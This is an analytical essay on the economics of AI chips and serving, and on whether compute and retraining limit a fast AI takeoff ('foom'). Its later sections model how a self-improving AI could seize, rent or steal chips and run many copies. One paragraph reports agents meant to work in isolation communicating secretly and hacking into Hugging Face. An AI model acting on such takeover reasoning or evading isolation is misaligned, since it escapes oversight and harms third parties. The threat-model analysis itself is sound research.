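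Cerebras's results show that demand is growing but is still small compared with the contract. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports adjusted revenue of $230.9 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 70% in a year, and a backlog of $26 billion. Much of the backlog comes from OpenAI. *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that revenue from cloud and other services rose 265% to $141.9 million, while hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. More of Cerebras's customers now seem to use its cloud services than buy its machines.

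Cerebras still loses money, with an adjusted operating margin of −14%. Some of the loss comes from expanding quickly, but it also means current prices for fast tokens don't yet cover all of the company's expenses. Cerebras plans to more than triple its revenue in 2027.

That plan depends heavily on OpenAI, which provided 34% of third-quarter revenue. In early December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was almost 20% below its revenue target for the fourth quarter. Cerebras shares fell nearly 18% the next day (Prior, 2026, *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras*). Days earlier, Cerebras and Nvidia had announced a joint system in which GB300 racks process prompts and CS-3 wafers generate the answers. Nvidia describes the system's market as the "premium range", so even the partners don't present wafers as the cheapest way to run a model.

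### An hour of model work and an hour of human work

Suppose a software engineer costs an employer $100 an hour, or about $200,000 a year. Epoch AI mentions reports that Apple lets some engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, and calculates that this buys about 5 million tokens written by Claude Opus 4.7. That is $60 per million, again apparently with prompts included. At 40 tokens per second, a model that writes without pause produces 144,000 tokens an hour:

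144,000 tokens × $60 per million ≈ $9

The model costs less than a tenth as much per hour as the engineer, and it writes about 12 times as much as a person could say in that hour. But some of the work will be wrong, and somebody has to check it. Suppose the engineer would need an hour for the task and takes 15 minutes to check the model's attempt, at a cost of $25. If the attempt fails, the engineer does the task from the beginning:

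expected cost = $9 + $25 + chance of failure × $100

At a 90% success rate, the expected cost is $44, less than half the cost of the engineer alone. The two costs are equal at a 34% success rate. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded on 21% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. At that rate, the expected cost would be $113, and using the model would lose money. If tokens were free, the expected cost would still be $104.

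Token prices therefore matter less here than reliability and the time people spend checking, though prices matter more when a company runs many agents at once. The $300 limit at Apple is already more than a third of what this engineer costs for an eight-hour day.

### A larger model or more reasoning

A larger model is worth using when its higher success rate saves more money than its tokens add in cost. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 cost about $35 an hour. Its size is secret, but its price is a useful example of what a more capable model might cost. It has to save $26 an hour to make up the difference from the $9 model. If a failure wastes one hour of an engineer's time, worth $100, its success rate has to be 26 percentage points higher. If a failure wastes a full day, worth $800, a little over 3 points is enough. Expensive models therefore make most sense for long or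 difficult work, although most tokens are used for easier tasks.

A developer who wants a better model can add total weights, add active weights or have the model reason for longer. Adding total weights is the cheapest option for a busy service with spare memory. In the K2.6 example with 1,000 users, doubling the total weights without changing the active ones lengthens each step from 9.5 to 12.4 milliseconds, so each token costs about 30% more. Writing twice as many tokens at least doubles the cost and also makes the KV cache longer. But a small company with just enough memory for its model would have to buy twice as much memory to double the total weights. Such a company is often better off with a smaller model that reasons for longer, especially if the company has few users.

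Longer reasoning helps mainly in fields such as mathematics and programming, where the model can test an answer and try again. It barely helps a model recall facts. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that lacks a necessary fact or skill will probably fail every time.

Speed is another reason to choose a smaller model. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that OpenAI runs on Cerebras wafers, has about 120 billion weights and writes up to 2,000 tokens per second. Its developers trained it to imitate a model more than ten times its size. In May 2026, Xie and colleagues doubted that its output was good enough to justify a contract worth billions, but expected a model of that size to match GPT-5.5 within a year. They thought many people would then pay for fast answers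 of that quality even if much better models existed. Ben Thompson of Stratechery expects demand for fast answers to last where people are waiting for them, such as when they talk to a device. For agents that work overnight, operators could use slower, cheaper hardware and spend the savings on a larger model or more attempts.

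## What would make a self-improving system wait: retraining and new chips

A company with enough chips to run a trillion-weight model can start another copy within minutes. Training a better model takes far more computing, which matters for one of the most debated scenarios in AI safety, called a fast takeoff or "foom". An AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one, until the system has gone from the ability of one person to that of a civilisation in days or even hours.

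In 2023 Jacob Cannell argued in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that hardware makes such a takeoff possible but unlikely. His first premise is that large gains require a newly trained successor. An AI can design a better network or learning method, but the new design needs new weights, and only training produces them. The second premise is that training takes a large share of all the suitable chips in the world. The third is that nobody can get many more chips within weeks. If all three are true, every round of improvement has to wait for a training run, and each run takes longer than the last because a more capable model needs more computation. (Cannell also doubts that better software could suddenly make up the difference, which is a separate question.)

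Nvidia was then making a few hundred thousand high-end chips a year, so Cannell put the world's total at under a million. He credited each with 10¹⁵ FLOP per second:

10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP per day

He estimated that training a human-level system takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. He based this on the brain, which handles about 10¹⁴ signals per second over some 10⁹ seconds (32 years) of learning, and allowed for how badly graphics chips suit the brain's sparse wiring. He also assumed that each level of ability takes ten times as much computation as the one before.

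If training a human-level AI takes 10²⁶ FLOP, training its first successor takes 10²⁷, which would keep all of those chips busy for about 12 days. If human level takes only 10²⁴, Cannell's numbers imply that an AI would gain two levels in a week, not the three he thought it might, and would finish the third on the thirteenth day.

Even this assumes that the AI controls all the chips. Cannell guessed that only about 10% were available to rent, and that renting all of them would cost over $20 million a day. The AI would also need a much better design than its competitors' and a way to train one model across data centres worldwide without losing much efficiency. He thought these conditions were unlikely to all hold at once.

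### The same sum with newer chips

Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. These are units of advertised speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts one H100 at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. Real training runs reach only part of the advertised speed. At 30%, the new total is:

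16 million × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 30% × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP per day

The table compares how long training runs of different sizes would take on Cannell's million chips at full speed and on the 16 million at 30%.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | Cannell's pool, 2023 | Chips running at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3 hours | 18 minutes |
| 10²⁶ | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 12 days | 29 hours |
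| 10²⁸ | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10²⁹ | 3 years | 4 months |

The bound is now much looser. Even if training a human-level AI takes 10²⁶ FLOP, an AI with all these chips could train a successor one level higher in little more than a day and another within two weeks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, about 40 million H100-equivalents would be running by the end of 2026.

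The low end of Cannell's range looks less likely than it did. Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and K2 can't do everything a person can. Training a human-level system with 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore require a considerably better method than K2's developers used.

Another part of Cannell's argument has held up better. He pointed out that the first human-level AI would probably need one of the world's largest computers for its own training, so it couldn't then find one thousands of times larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 30% of advertised speed, that is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP per day, about what Cannell attributed to the whole world. All the AI chips then running had only nine times OpenAI's computing power. An AI that started on OpenAI's chips and took over every other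 AI chip on Earth would gain less than one of Cannell's levels from the extra hardware.

The nearest source of extra computing would be the company's own fleet. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve customers and the rest for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If 2025 was similar, final runs took less than a quarter of the fleet, and devoting the whole fleet to one model would provide at least four times as much computing as those runs used. Meanwhile, the company would lose its revenue and have to stop the experiments that researchers use to find out whether a new design is worth training at full size.

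Renting or stealing chips elsewhere would mean dealing with a few very large owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a tenth of all running chips could still be rented, that would be 1.6 million H100-equivalents, more than Cannell's entire pool. The real share is probably lower, because the price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026 as supply tightened. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Somebody would notice an AI trying to make a deal of that size on its own, or stealing that much capacity.

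### One training run for a trillion-weight model

Training a dense trillion-weight model on 20 trillion tokens, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One WSE-3 would need 244 years at its estimated dense speed of 15.6 petaFLOP/s. Cerebras can link up to 2,048 of its CS-3 machines, according to All About Industries. Together they would need six weeks, or five days at the advertised speed for sparse arithmetic.

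Six weeks is still too short, because it assumes that the wafers calculate at full speed the whole time. When Cerebras launched the chip, it said that 2,048 machines could train Llama 70B from scratch in a day, which implies about 30% of full dense speed. Llama 2, the current version at the time, had trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the cluster could do 2.8 × 10²⁴ in a day at full speed. At 30%, the trillion-weight model would take almost five months.

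Sparse models take much less arithmetic. The next table applies the 30% figure to the dense model and to a sparse one like Kimi K2.

| Hardware | Dense, at full speed | Dense, at 30% | Like Kimi K2, at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One WSE-3 | 244 years | 810 years | 20 years |
| 2,048 WSE-3s | 6 weeks | 21 weeks | 4 days |
| A site with 300,000 H100-equivalents | 2.3 days | 8 days | 5 hours |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 10 hours | 32 hours | 48 minutes |

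The last row is theoretical, since the fleet is spread over many sites. The third row is more realistic. By Epoch AI's count, the largest single data centre had 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and the capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since 2024. If that continued, one site would have passed a million around mid-2026.

This weakens Cannell's second premise for models of this size, because a leading company can now train a dense trillion-weight model in about a week at one site. It also resolves much of his concern about distributed training. He thought that without an efficient way to combine distant data centres, useful computing power would be 10 to 100 times lower and each cycle 10 to 100 times longer. That limit was serious in his scenario, where the whole world had a million chips, but a single building or campus may now have that many. It still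 applies to an AI that has to assemble its computing power from scattered rented or stolen machines.

His premise remains plausible for the largest models. Developers tend to use extra chips to train bigger models rather than to shorten training, and an AI trying to build the most capable successor might do the same.

### Training a model that does not fit on a wafer

Training a model takes more memory than running it. Each weight takes 20 bytes, including the extra numbers used to adjust it, so a trillion weights need about 20 TB, or the memory of 455 wafers.

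Cerebras avoids this by keeping the weights in a separate memory unit, MemoryX, and sending them to the wafer one layer at a time. The wafer applies the first layer to a large batch of text, keeps the results, discards the weights and receives the second layer. After the last layer, it compares the model's predictions with the actual text. MemoryX then sends the layers again in reverse order, and the wafer calculates how each weight should change. It sends these changes to MemoryX, which updates the weights.

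A cluster works the same way. Every wafer receives the same weights but a different part of the text, and the system adds up the changes the wafers compute before updating the weights.

Streaming is too slow for conversation, but in training the text already exists, so the wafer can process many thousands of tokens each time a layer arrives. The number needed to keep it busy is:

tokens per wafer = FLOP per second × bytes per weight ÷ (2 × link speed)

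With 16-bit weights and a link of 150 GB per second, this comes to about 104,000 tokens. The wafer's 44 GB also has to hold intermediate results for all those tokens, so the batch may have to be smaller, which would leave the wafer idle part of the time while weights load.

The narrow link also limits how much a cluster can speed up training. A trillion 16-bit weights take 13 seconds to reach a wafer, and they have to arrive twice per step, so each step takes at least 27 seconds, however many wafers share the work. If each step covers 60 million tokens, a large batch by current standards, training on 20 trillion tokens takes 333,000 steps, or at least 103 days. This limit makes little difference for the dense model, because its arithmetic already takes longer than that at 30% of full speed.

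A sparse model loses most of its advantage because a large batch uses nearly all the experts, and all trillion weights still have to arrive. With 15.5 trillion tokens and the same batch size, training would take at least 80 days instead of the four in the table. Cerebras might avoid this by keeping the layers on the wafers, as it does when running a model, but each copy would then need at least the 455 wafers mentioned above.

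Cerebras has shown that streaming works with a trillion weights. Cerebras (2024) announced in December that it and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, had begun training a model of that size on a single CS-3. The weights were in a 55 TB memory unit made from ordinary server memory, which the team obtained and set up within days. The model's predictions improved over the first training steps. The researchers then moved the run to two machines and to 16 without changing the code, and 16 machines were 15.3 times as fast as one.

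The demonstration mainly shows that the memory is large enough and the software works. If the model was dense, 16 machines at 30% of full speed would need about 50 years to complete a training run of 20 trillion tokens. Cerebras did not publish how many tokens per second the machines processed, so the speedup shows how well they worked together but not how fast each one was. A self-improving AI could use a single wafer to test whether a trillion-weight design is stable early in training, but not to find out what the finished model could do.

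### Whether a successor has to start from scratch

The first premise is the easiest to dispute. One reader of Cannell's essay expected human-level AI researchers to do large training runs only occasionally. Most of the time they would adjust existing models, combine them and adjust the result, so each round of improvement could be quick. Another reader expected the first few generations to take a few months each, with each one less than twice as good as the one before.

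Cannell agreed with much of this, but replied that large training runs would stay important as long as models acquire most of their lasting knowledge that way. Graphics chips process existing text very efficiently because they can handle all of it in parallel. They are much less efficient when a model writes one token after another, so a model gathers its own experience more slowly than it learns from human writing. He thought models might move to shorter, more frequent training, somewhat as the brain replays the day's events during sleep. Training would then be continuous, but it would still take a lot of computing.

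Developments since then support the readers' view of how much an existing model can gain. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, apparently improved on K3 through later training alone. Adjusting a model can also take very little hardware. Cerebras claims that four CS-3 machines can fine-tune a model with 70 billion weights in a day, while training one from scratch in the same time takes all 2,048. But fine-tuning usually means a small amount of extra training on chosen examples, and the trial-and-error learning behind K3.1 Pro probably took much more.

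Trial and error also has delays that extra chips can't remove. K3's chip-design project lasted 48 hours, and a model learning from projects like that has to wait until the end to find out whether its work succeeded. More chips would let it attempt thousands of projects at once, but each would still take two days. Faster token generation shortens only the time the model spends writing, not the time it spends waiting for other programs to run.

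Retraining therefore firmly limits only some kinds of improvement. An AI can improve its skills in programming or mathematics without a new base model. A different number of layers or a larger store of facts requires new weights, although the AI can speed up their training by having the new model imitate the old one. Cannell's bound applies best to the large jumps in ability that a fast takeoff would require, and it gives little reason to expect a wait before smaller ones.

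### How quickly more chips can arrive

Making an advanced chip takes more than 20 weeks, and the buyer then has to install it. According to Epoch AI, installation took CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, about three months in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. An AI that ordered chips today would therefore wait about half a year for the first ones, even if a factory could start on them immediately.

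Factories have little room for such an order. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) said in November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Kelly's *‘Now, compute is revenue’* (2026) reports that Nvidia's data-centre revenue had more than doubled in a year by August, but supply was still a concern. The main manufacturer, TSMC, already gets about a third of its revenue from AI chips, according to Prickett Morgan's *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (2026). Even if TSMC made nothing else, its output of AI chips could therefore only about triple, and would probably grow less than that, because many of its production lines can't make the most advanced chips.

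More than that would take new factories. TSMC began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021, and volume production started at the end of 2024. Most AI chips also need advanced packaging, which mounts a processor beside its HBM. Packaging has its own production lines and shortages.

Supply is nevertheless growing very quickly by the standards of heavy industry. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. At the 2.6-fold annual growth in total capacity, the world adds about 2% a week, and a tenfold increase takes nearly two and a half years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected slightly slower growth of 2.25-fold a year, with chips becoming 1.35 times as efficient and production growing 1.65-fold. Cannell counts a tenfold increase as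 one level, so his third premise seems right for the world as a whole.

A single company can increase its computing faster than the world's supply grows by outbidding others for chips. Anthropic's spending on computing reportedly doubled from about $3 billion to $6 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026, and Epoch AI puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third. This was possible because other companies had already ordered or installed the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, so taking over all the rest would have increased their combined computing at most five- to sevenfold. Epoch AI calculates that if their combined computing quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their computing could grow only as fast as factories made new chips.

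Electricity and money would slow growth further. OpenAI's fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Ten million more H100-equivalents would need 11 gigawatts at that efficiency, although newer chips do more work for the same power. AI computing already uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In June 2026, the five largest owners of AI chips were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. An AI would have to persuade somebody to spend much more, or earn the money itself.

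### A hundred thousand wafers

Wafer-scale chips might avoid some of these shortages, since they need neither HBM nor the packaging that goes with it. In a 2021 thought experiment, a buyer spends $10 billion on a computer to train a single model. Of that, $2 billion buys 100,000 wafers at $20,000 each. The other $8 billion pays for everything around them, assuming mass production would make power supplies, cooling and assembly much cheaper.

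The estimated price of a wafer was about right, but the rest of the machine has stayed expensive. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one CS-3 cost $450,000, so the parts for 100,000 machines would cost $45 billion, before any profit for Cerebras. The machines would draw 2.5 gigawatts, more than OpenAI's whole fleet did at the end of 2025.

No company makes wafer-scale machines in numbers close to these. Cerebras sold $68.9 million of hardware in the third quarter of 2026, enough for roughly 70 to 140 systems at $500,000 to $1 million each. It also builds systems for its own cloud service, but even its contract with OpenAI covers at most 30,000 by 2028. At 10,000 a year, building 100,000 would take a decade. An AI that needed 2,048 of them for a training run would have to take them from customers already using them.

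OpenAI nevertheless had a computer fleet of about that power at the end of 2025. With 16-bit numbers, one WSE-3 is about as fast as 16 H100s, so 100,000 wafers would equal 1.6 million H100s, slightly fewer than OpenAI was using then. OpenAI had about 100,000 two years earlier and quadrupled its computing power each year. That 17-fold increase is more than one of Cannell's levels, and it took two years for a company with billions of dollars and the cooperation of the largest cloud providers.

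## What a self-improving system could do on the chips that exist

Without new chips, an AI could still think faster, run more copies of itself, or find software that gets more out of each operation. It could start on all three within hours. The gains are harder to predict, because speed and extra copies compete for the same hardware, and testing new software also takes computing.

### Thinking faster

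Wafer-scale chips run a trillion-weight model at about 1,000 tokens per second, and Cerebras says its newest wafers can reach 2,000 or more on larger models. Comparing this with human thought requires a rate for thought, which nobody can measure directly. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development, treats 500 words per second as 50 times human speed, which implies that people think at 10 words, or about 13 tokens, per second. On this assumption, 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second is 75 to 150 times the speed of human thought. It is 300 to 600 times the speed of speech.

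A model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) start from a test in which models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens on AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. They count this as one researcher's working day. Over eight hours, that is 17 tokens per second, close to the assumed human rate, and a model writing 1,000 tokens per second would finish in about eight minutes. But they allow for 50,000 to 5 million tokens per day of work. At 5 million, the same model would take 83 minutes, making it less than six times as fast as a person.

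Waiting reduces the gain further. Suppose a researcher needs 32 hours to plan a new training method and write the code, and then 24 hours for a trial training run. An AI that thinks 75 times as fast finishes the planning and coding in 26 minutes, but the trial run still takes 24 hours:

(32 + 24) ÷ (32 ÷ 75 + 24) ≈ 2.3

The project goes 2.3 times as fast. Doubling the AI's speed again would save only another 13 minutes.

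The fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 14 times as fast as the standard one but finished office tasks only 5.6 times as fast. By the same formula, about 12% of the standard version's time must have gone to something other than writing, so even a model that wrote instantly would have finished less than nine times as fast.

Running many trials at once doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the one before. Ten such 24-hour trials take ten days, however quickly the AI plans them.

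### Running more copies

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 ends with a leading company running about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed. This takes 6% of the company's computing power, or about 900,000 of its 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. Most of the copies run on 10,000 chips the company designed to run models, each with 17.8 TB of memory that it can read at 720 TB per second. Both figures are somewhat higher than those of the Nvidia rack in Epoch AI's example, which costs about $4.5 million, but Dean expects each new chip to cost $600,000.

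The company can then choose between running more copies and running faster ones. For a dense model with 10 trillion weights, Dean calculates that one chip could hold the weights in 5 TB and the KV caches of 440 requests in another 11 TB. It could read all 16 TB of data 45 times a second, so 1,000 chips would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second. If the company instead spread each model over ten chips and served only ten requests at a time with it, the same 1,000 chips would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second, 30 times as fast.

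Dean expects the best model to shrink to 2 trillion weights by the end of 2027, which would increase both the number of copies and their speed. The forecast's detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, or 32 times human speed. Its summary gives a million copies at 50 times human speed, which would require 2.6 times as many tokens per second in total.

The summary's figure is hard to reconcile with the hardware. Dean estimates speed from memory bandwidth alone, but a dense model with 2 trillion weights also needs 4 × 10¹² FLOP per token. A million copies each writing 667 tokens per second would need 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, about a third more than a million H100s can do with 8-bit numbers. The table's version needs about half of what the H100s can do, which is realistic. However, Dean's caches are far larger than necessary. They take up 25 GB for a text of 20,000 tokens,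 while Kimi K3 needs about 280 MB.

### How many copies today's chips could run

Epoch AI's estimate of the world's token supply offers an independent check. It covers only Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which had about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Those chips could generate 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year. If the rest of the world's AI computing power is equally productive, total supply could reach 14 billion to 580 billion tokens a second by the end of 2027.

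Dean's AI researchers get 6% of the computing of a company that has 15% of the world's, or just under 1% of the world's total. At Epoch AI's rates, that would produce between 130 million and 5.2 billion tokens a second. The summary's 667 million is well within this range. So a million fast copies seem plausible for a model like K2.6, which uses 32 billion weights per token, but Dean's model does about 60 times as much arithmetic.

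The next table compares the forecast with hardware that companies had bought or ordered by the end of 2025. The figures for OpenAI's fleet assume that Blackwell racks running K2.6 supply 6% of its computing power and that each copy gets 35 tokens per second, the minimum that Epoch AI considers acceptable to users. The last row assumes that OpenAI's first 750 megawatts of Cerebras machines all run K3 in the 59-wafer layout at 1,000 tokens per second.

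| Hardware | Copies | Multiple of human speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, summary | 1 million | 50 |
| AI 2027, detailed table | 600,000 | 32 |
| 6% of OpenAI's fleet, prompts of 8,000 tokens | 6.8 million | 2.6 |
| 6% of OpenAI's fleet, prompts of 128,000 tokens | 170,000 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI's Cerebras machines, installed by 2028 | 30,000 to 95,000 | 75 |

Research usually involves long texts, so the fourth row is probably more realistic than the third. OpenAI could therefore already run a workforce of this size, but at a small multiple of human speed. To make every copy fast, it would need most of the computing capacity covered by a contract worth more than $20 billion, and it would have far fewer copies.

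Those chips are also needed to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as supply. A company that runs more AI researchers therefore has to turn away customers or run fewer experiments.

Chan and colleagues get much larger numbers by assigning all of a company's capacity for running models to research. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. At 500,000 tokens per researcher per working day, that equals 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which counts only workers for tasks that AI can already do. Chan and colleagues apply it to future systems with expert skills, and assume that these will need no more compute to run than current ones.

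Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so even the low end would be an enormous increase. But 20 million researchers wouldn't produce results thousands of times as fast. Some problems have to be solved in order, and people who work separately often repeat each other's work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a report by Phil Trammell, who argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results could limit progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

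AI agents can organise themselves to some degree. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation communicated over a makeshift message board, and some hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A break-in is easier to divide among agents than most research, though, because they can look for weaknesses separately and only one has to find a way in.

### Whether much better software is waiting to be found

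Better software could matter more than speed or copies, since a large enough improvement would let each existing chip do the work of many. Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument for this, quoted in Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, starts with the brain's slowness. A neuron can perform about 100 sequential steps per second, while a chip can perform a billion. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but not the reverse, so Yudkowsky thinks a skilled designer could build general intelligence with fewer operations than the brain uses. He also points to AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself.

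Cannell replies that a chip with 100 billion transistors would waste nearly all of them if it performed one instruction at a time. Chips get their power from doing many operations at once, and modern AI systems already depend on this. AlphaZero trained on 5,000 of Google's AI chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime. Unlike the world, Go is also simple enough that a small network can learn to predict it completely.

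Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models will never reach superintelligence, and that somebody will eventually find an algorithm that learns as the brain does. He thinks such a system could train from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing that companies used for language models in 2022. He expects zero to 30 person-years of research between its first impressive results and superintelligence, whereas he reads AI 2027 as putting millions of person-years into the same gap.

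Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building it fit into a small genome, and humans used the same design, unmodified, to invent farming, computers and rockets. He argues that something important must be left to discover, because nobody knows how the cortex works. Some object that somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes answers that people sometimes miss simple ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases, and that the Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

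Byrnes expects language models to be no more than a helpful tool in the search for a new type of AI. That looks less certain now that these models write most of the code at the companies that build them.

A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objects that language models have a simple core too. A 30-page guide could explain most of it, yet developing it took many years of research. The reader adds that developers could combine a new algorithm with existing language models, which would make progress more gradual.

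Cannell thinks the search for better designs is mostly over. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution produced similar designs in several distant lineages, and AI researchers then found the same one, neural networks whose learning approximately follows probability theory. He compares this to video games, where programmers needed only a few years to get nearly all the performance out of each new console. Even the cleverest engineer probably couldn't run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari. He thinks each further year of smooth progress makes it less likely that a design thousands of times better exists.

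The last of these arguments seems weak, because steady improvement within one family of methods is little evidence of when somebody will find another. The comparison with the brain is more useful. By Cannell's figures, a brain processes about 10²³ signals while it learns, a thirtieth of the operations it took to train Kimi K2, which still can't do everything a person can. If a signal is worth about one operation, a method as efficient as the brain would cut the operations needed by a factor of at least 30. That is one and a half of Cannell's tenfold levels, enough to matter a great deal but far short of a jump to the ability of a civilisation.

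Gains of this size also happen without any breakthrough. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. At that rate, efficiency rises tenfold, which is one of Cannell's levels, in about 15 months. A fast takeoff would need several of these levels within days.

Byrnes, however, allows 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for a human-level mind at human speed. If he is right, the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 had enough compute for over 300 million such minds, which matches his expectation of hundreds of millions.

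Memory limits could reduce this number considerably. Copies can share one set of weights only while those weights stay identical, and Byrnes expects human-level AI to keep learning on the job. If each copy needed its own 100 GB (his revised limit) and each chip had 80 GB, like an H100, only about 13 million copies would fit. More would fit if each copy could store what it learned as a small addition to shared weights.

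### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

Millions of AI researchers could search for better software around the clock, but they would have to test their ideas, and the number of chips available for testing would stay the same. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe progress with this formula:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

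A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as A rises. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. Whitfill and Wu assume λ is at most 1, because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way.

Research uses both labour and computing, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments better or learning more from small ones. An intelligence explosion, in which progress speeds up further progress, is then possible if φ + λ is greater than 1. If the elasticity is below 1, adding researchers eventually achieves nothing unless chips are added too. An explosion would then require φ to be greater than 1, in which case human researchers could have set one off alone,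 and Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

They estimated the elasticity from 27 company-years of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using how computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They did this once for computing in general and once for experiments close to the size of each company's largest models.

| Data | Elasticity, computing in general | Elasticity, large experiments |
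|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, so they treat −0.10 as zero. The two columns lead to opposite conclusions because the price of computing fell while models grew. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as one would expect if computing can replace labour. But a single full-size experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies didn't rely more on people in response, which suggests that people can't replace such experiments.

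Neither estimate is firm. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. They describe the first estimate as similar in every check, but it falls to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they use different computing prices.

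The disagreement depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand of them with the computing needed for one full training run. This already works for some questions, such as how loss falls with size, but less well for methods that help only large models. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, but they also make the next full-sized model bigger, so they don't solve the problem by themselves. The AI systems doing the research would have to become better than people at drawing conclusions from small trials.

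AI 2027 predicts very fast progress but still treats experiments as scarce. In Dean's forecast, the leading company raises the share of its computing used for experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. It uses only 6% to run AI researchers because additional ones would have too few chips for their experiments.

### How fast progress could feed on itself

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies such explosions, is one of the co-authors of the paper by Chan and colleagues. They set computing aside and ask whether research alone could speed up after full automation. The answer depends on a quantity they call the returns to research effort:

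r = λ ÷ (1 − φ)

If r is greater than 1, each improvement adds enough automated research to make the next one come faster. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

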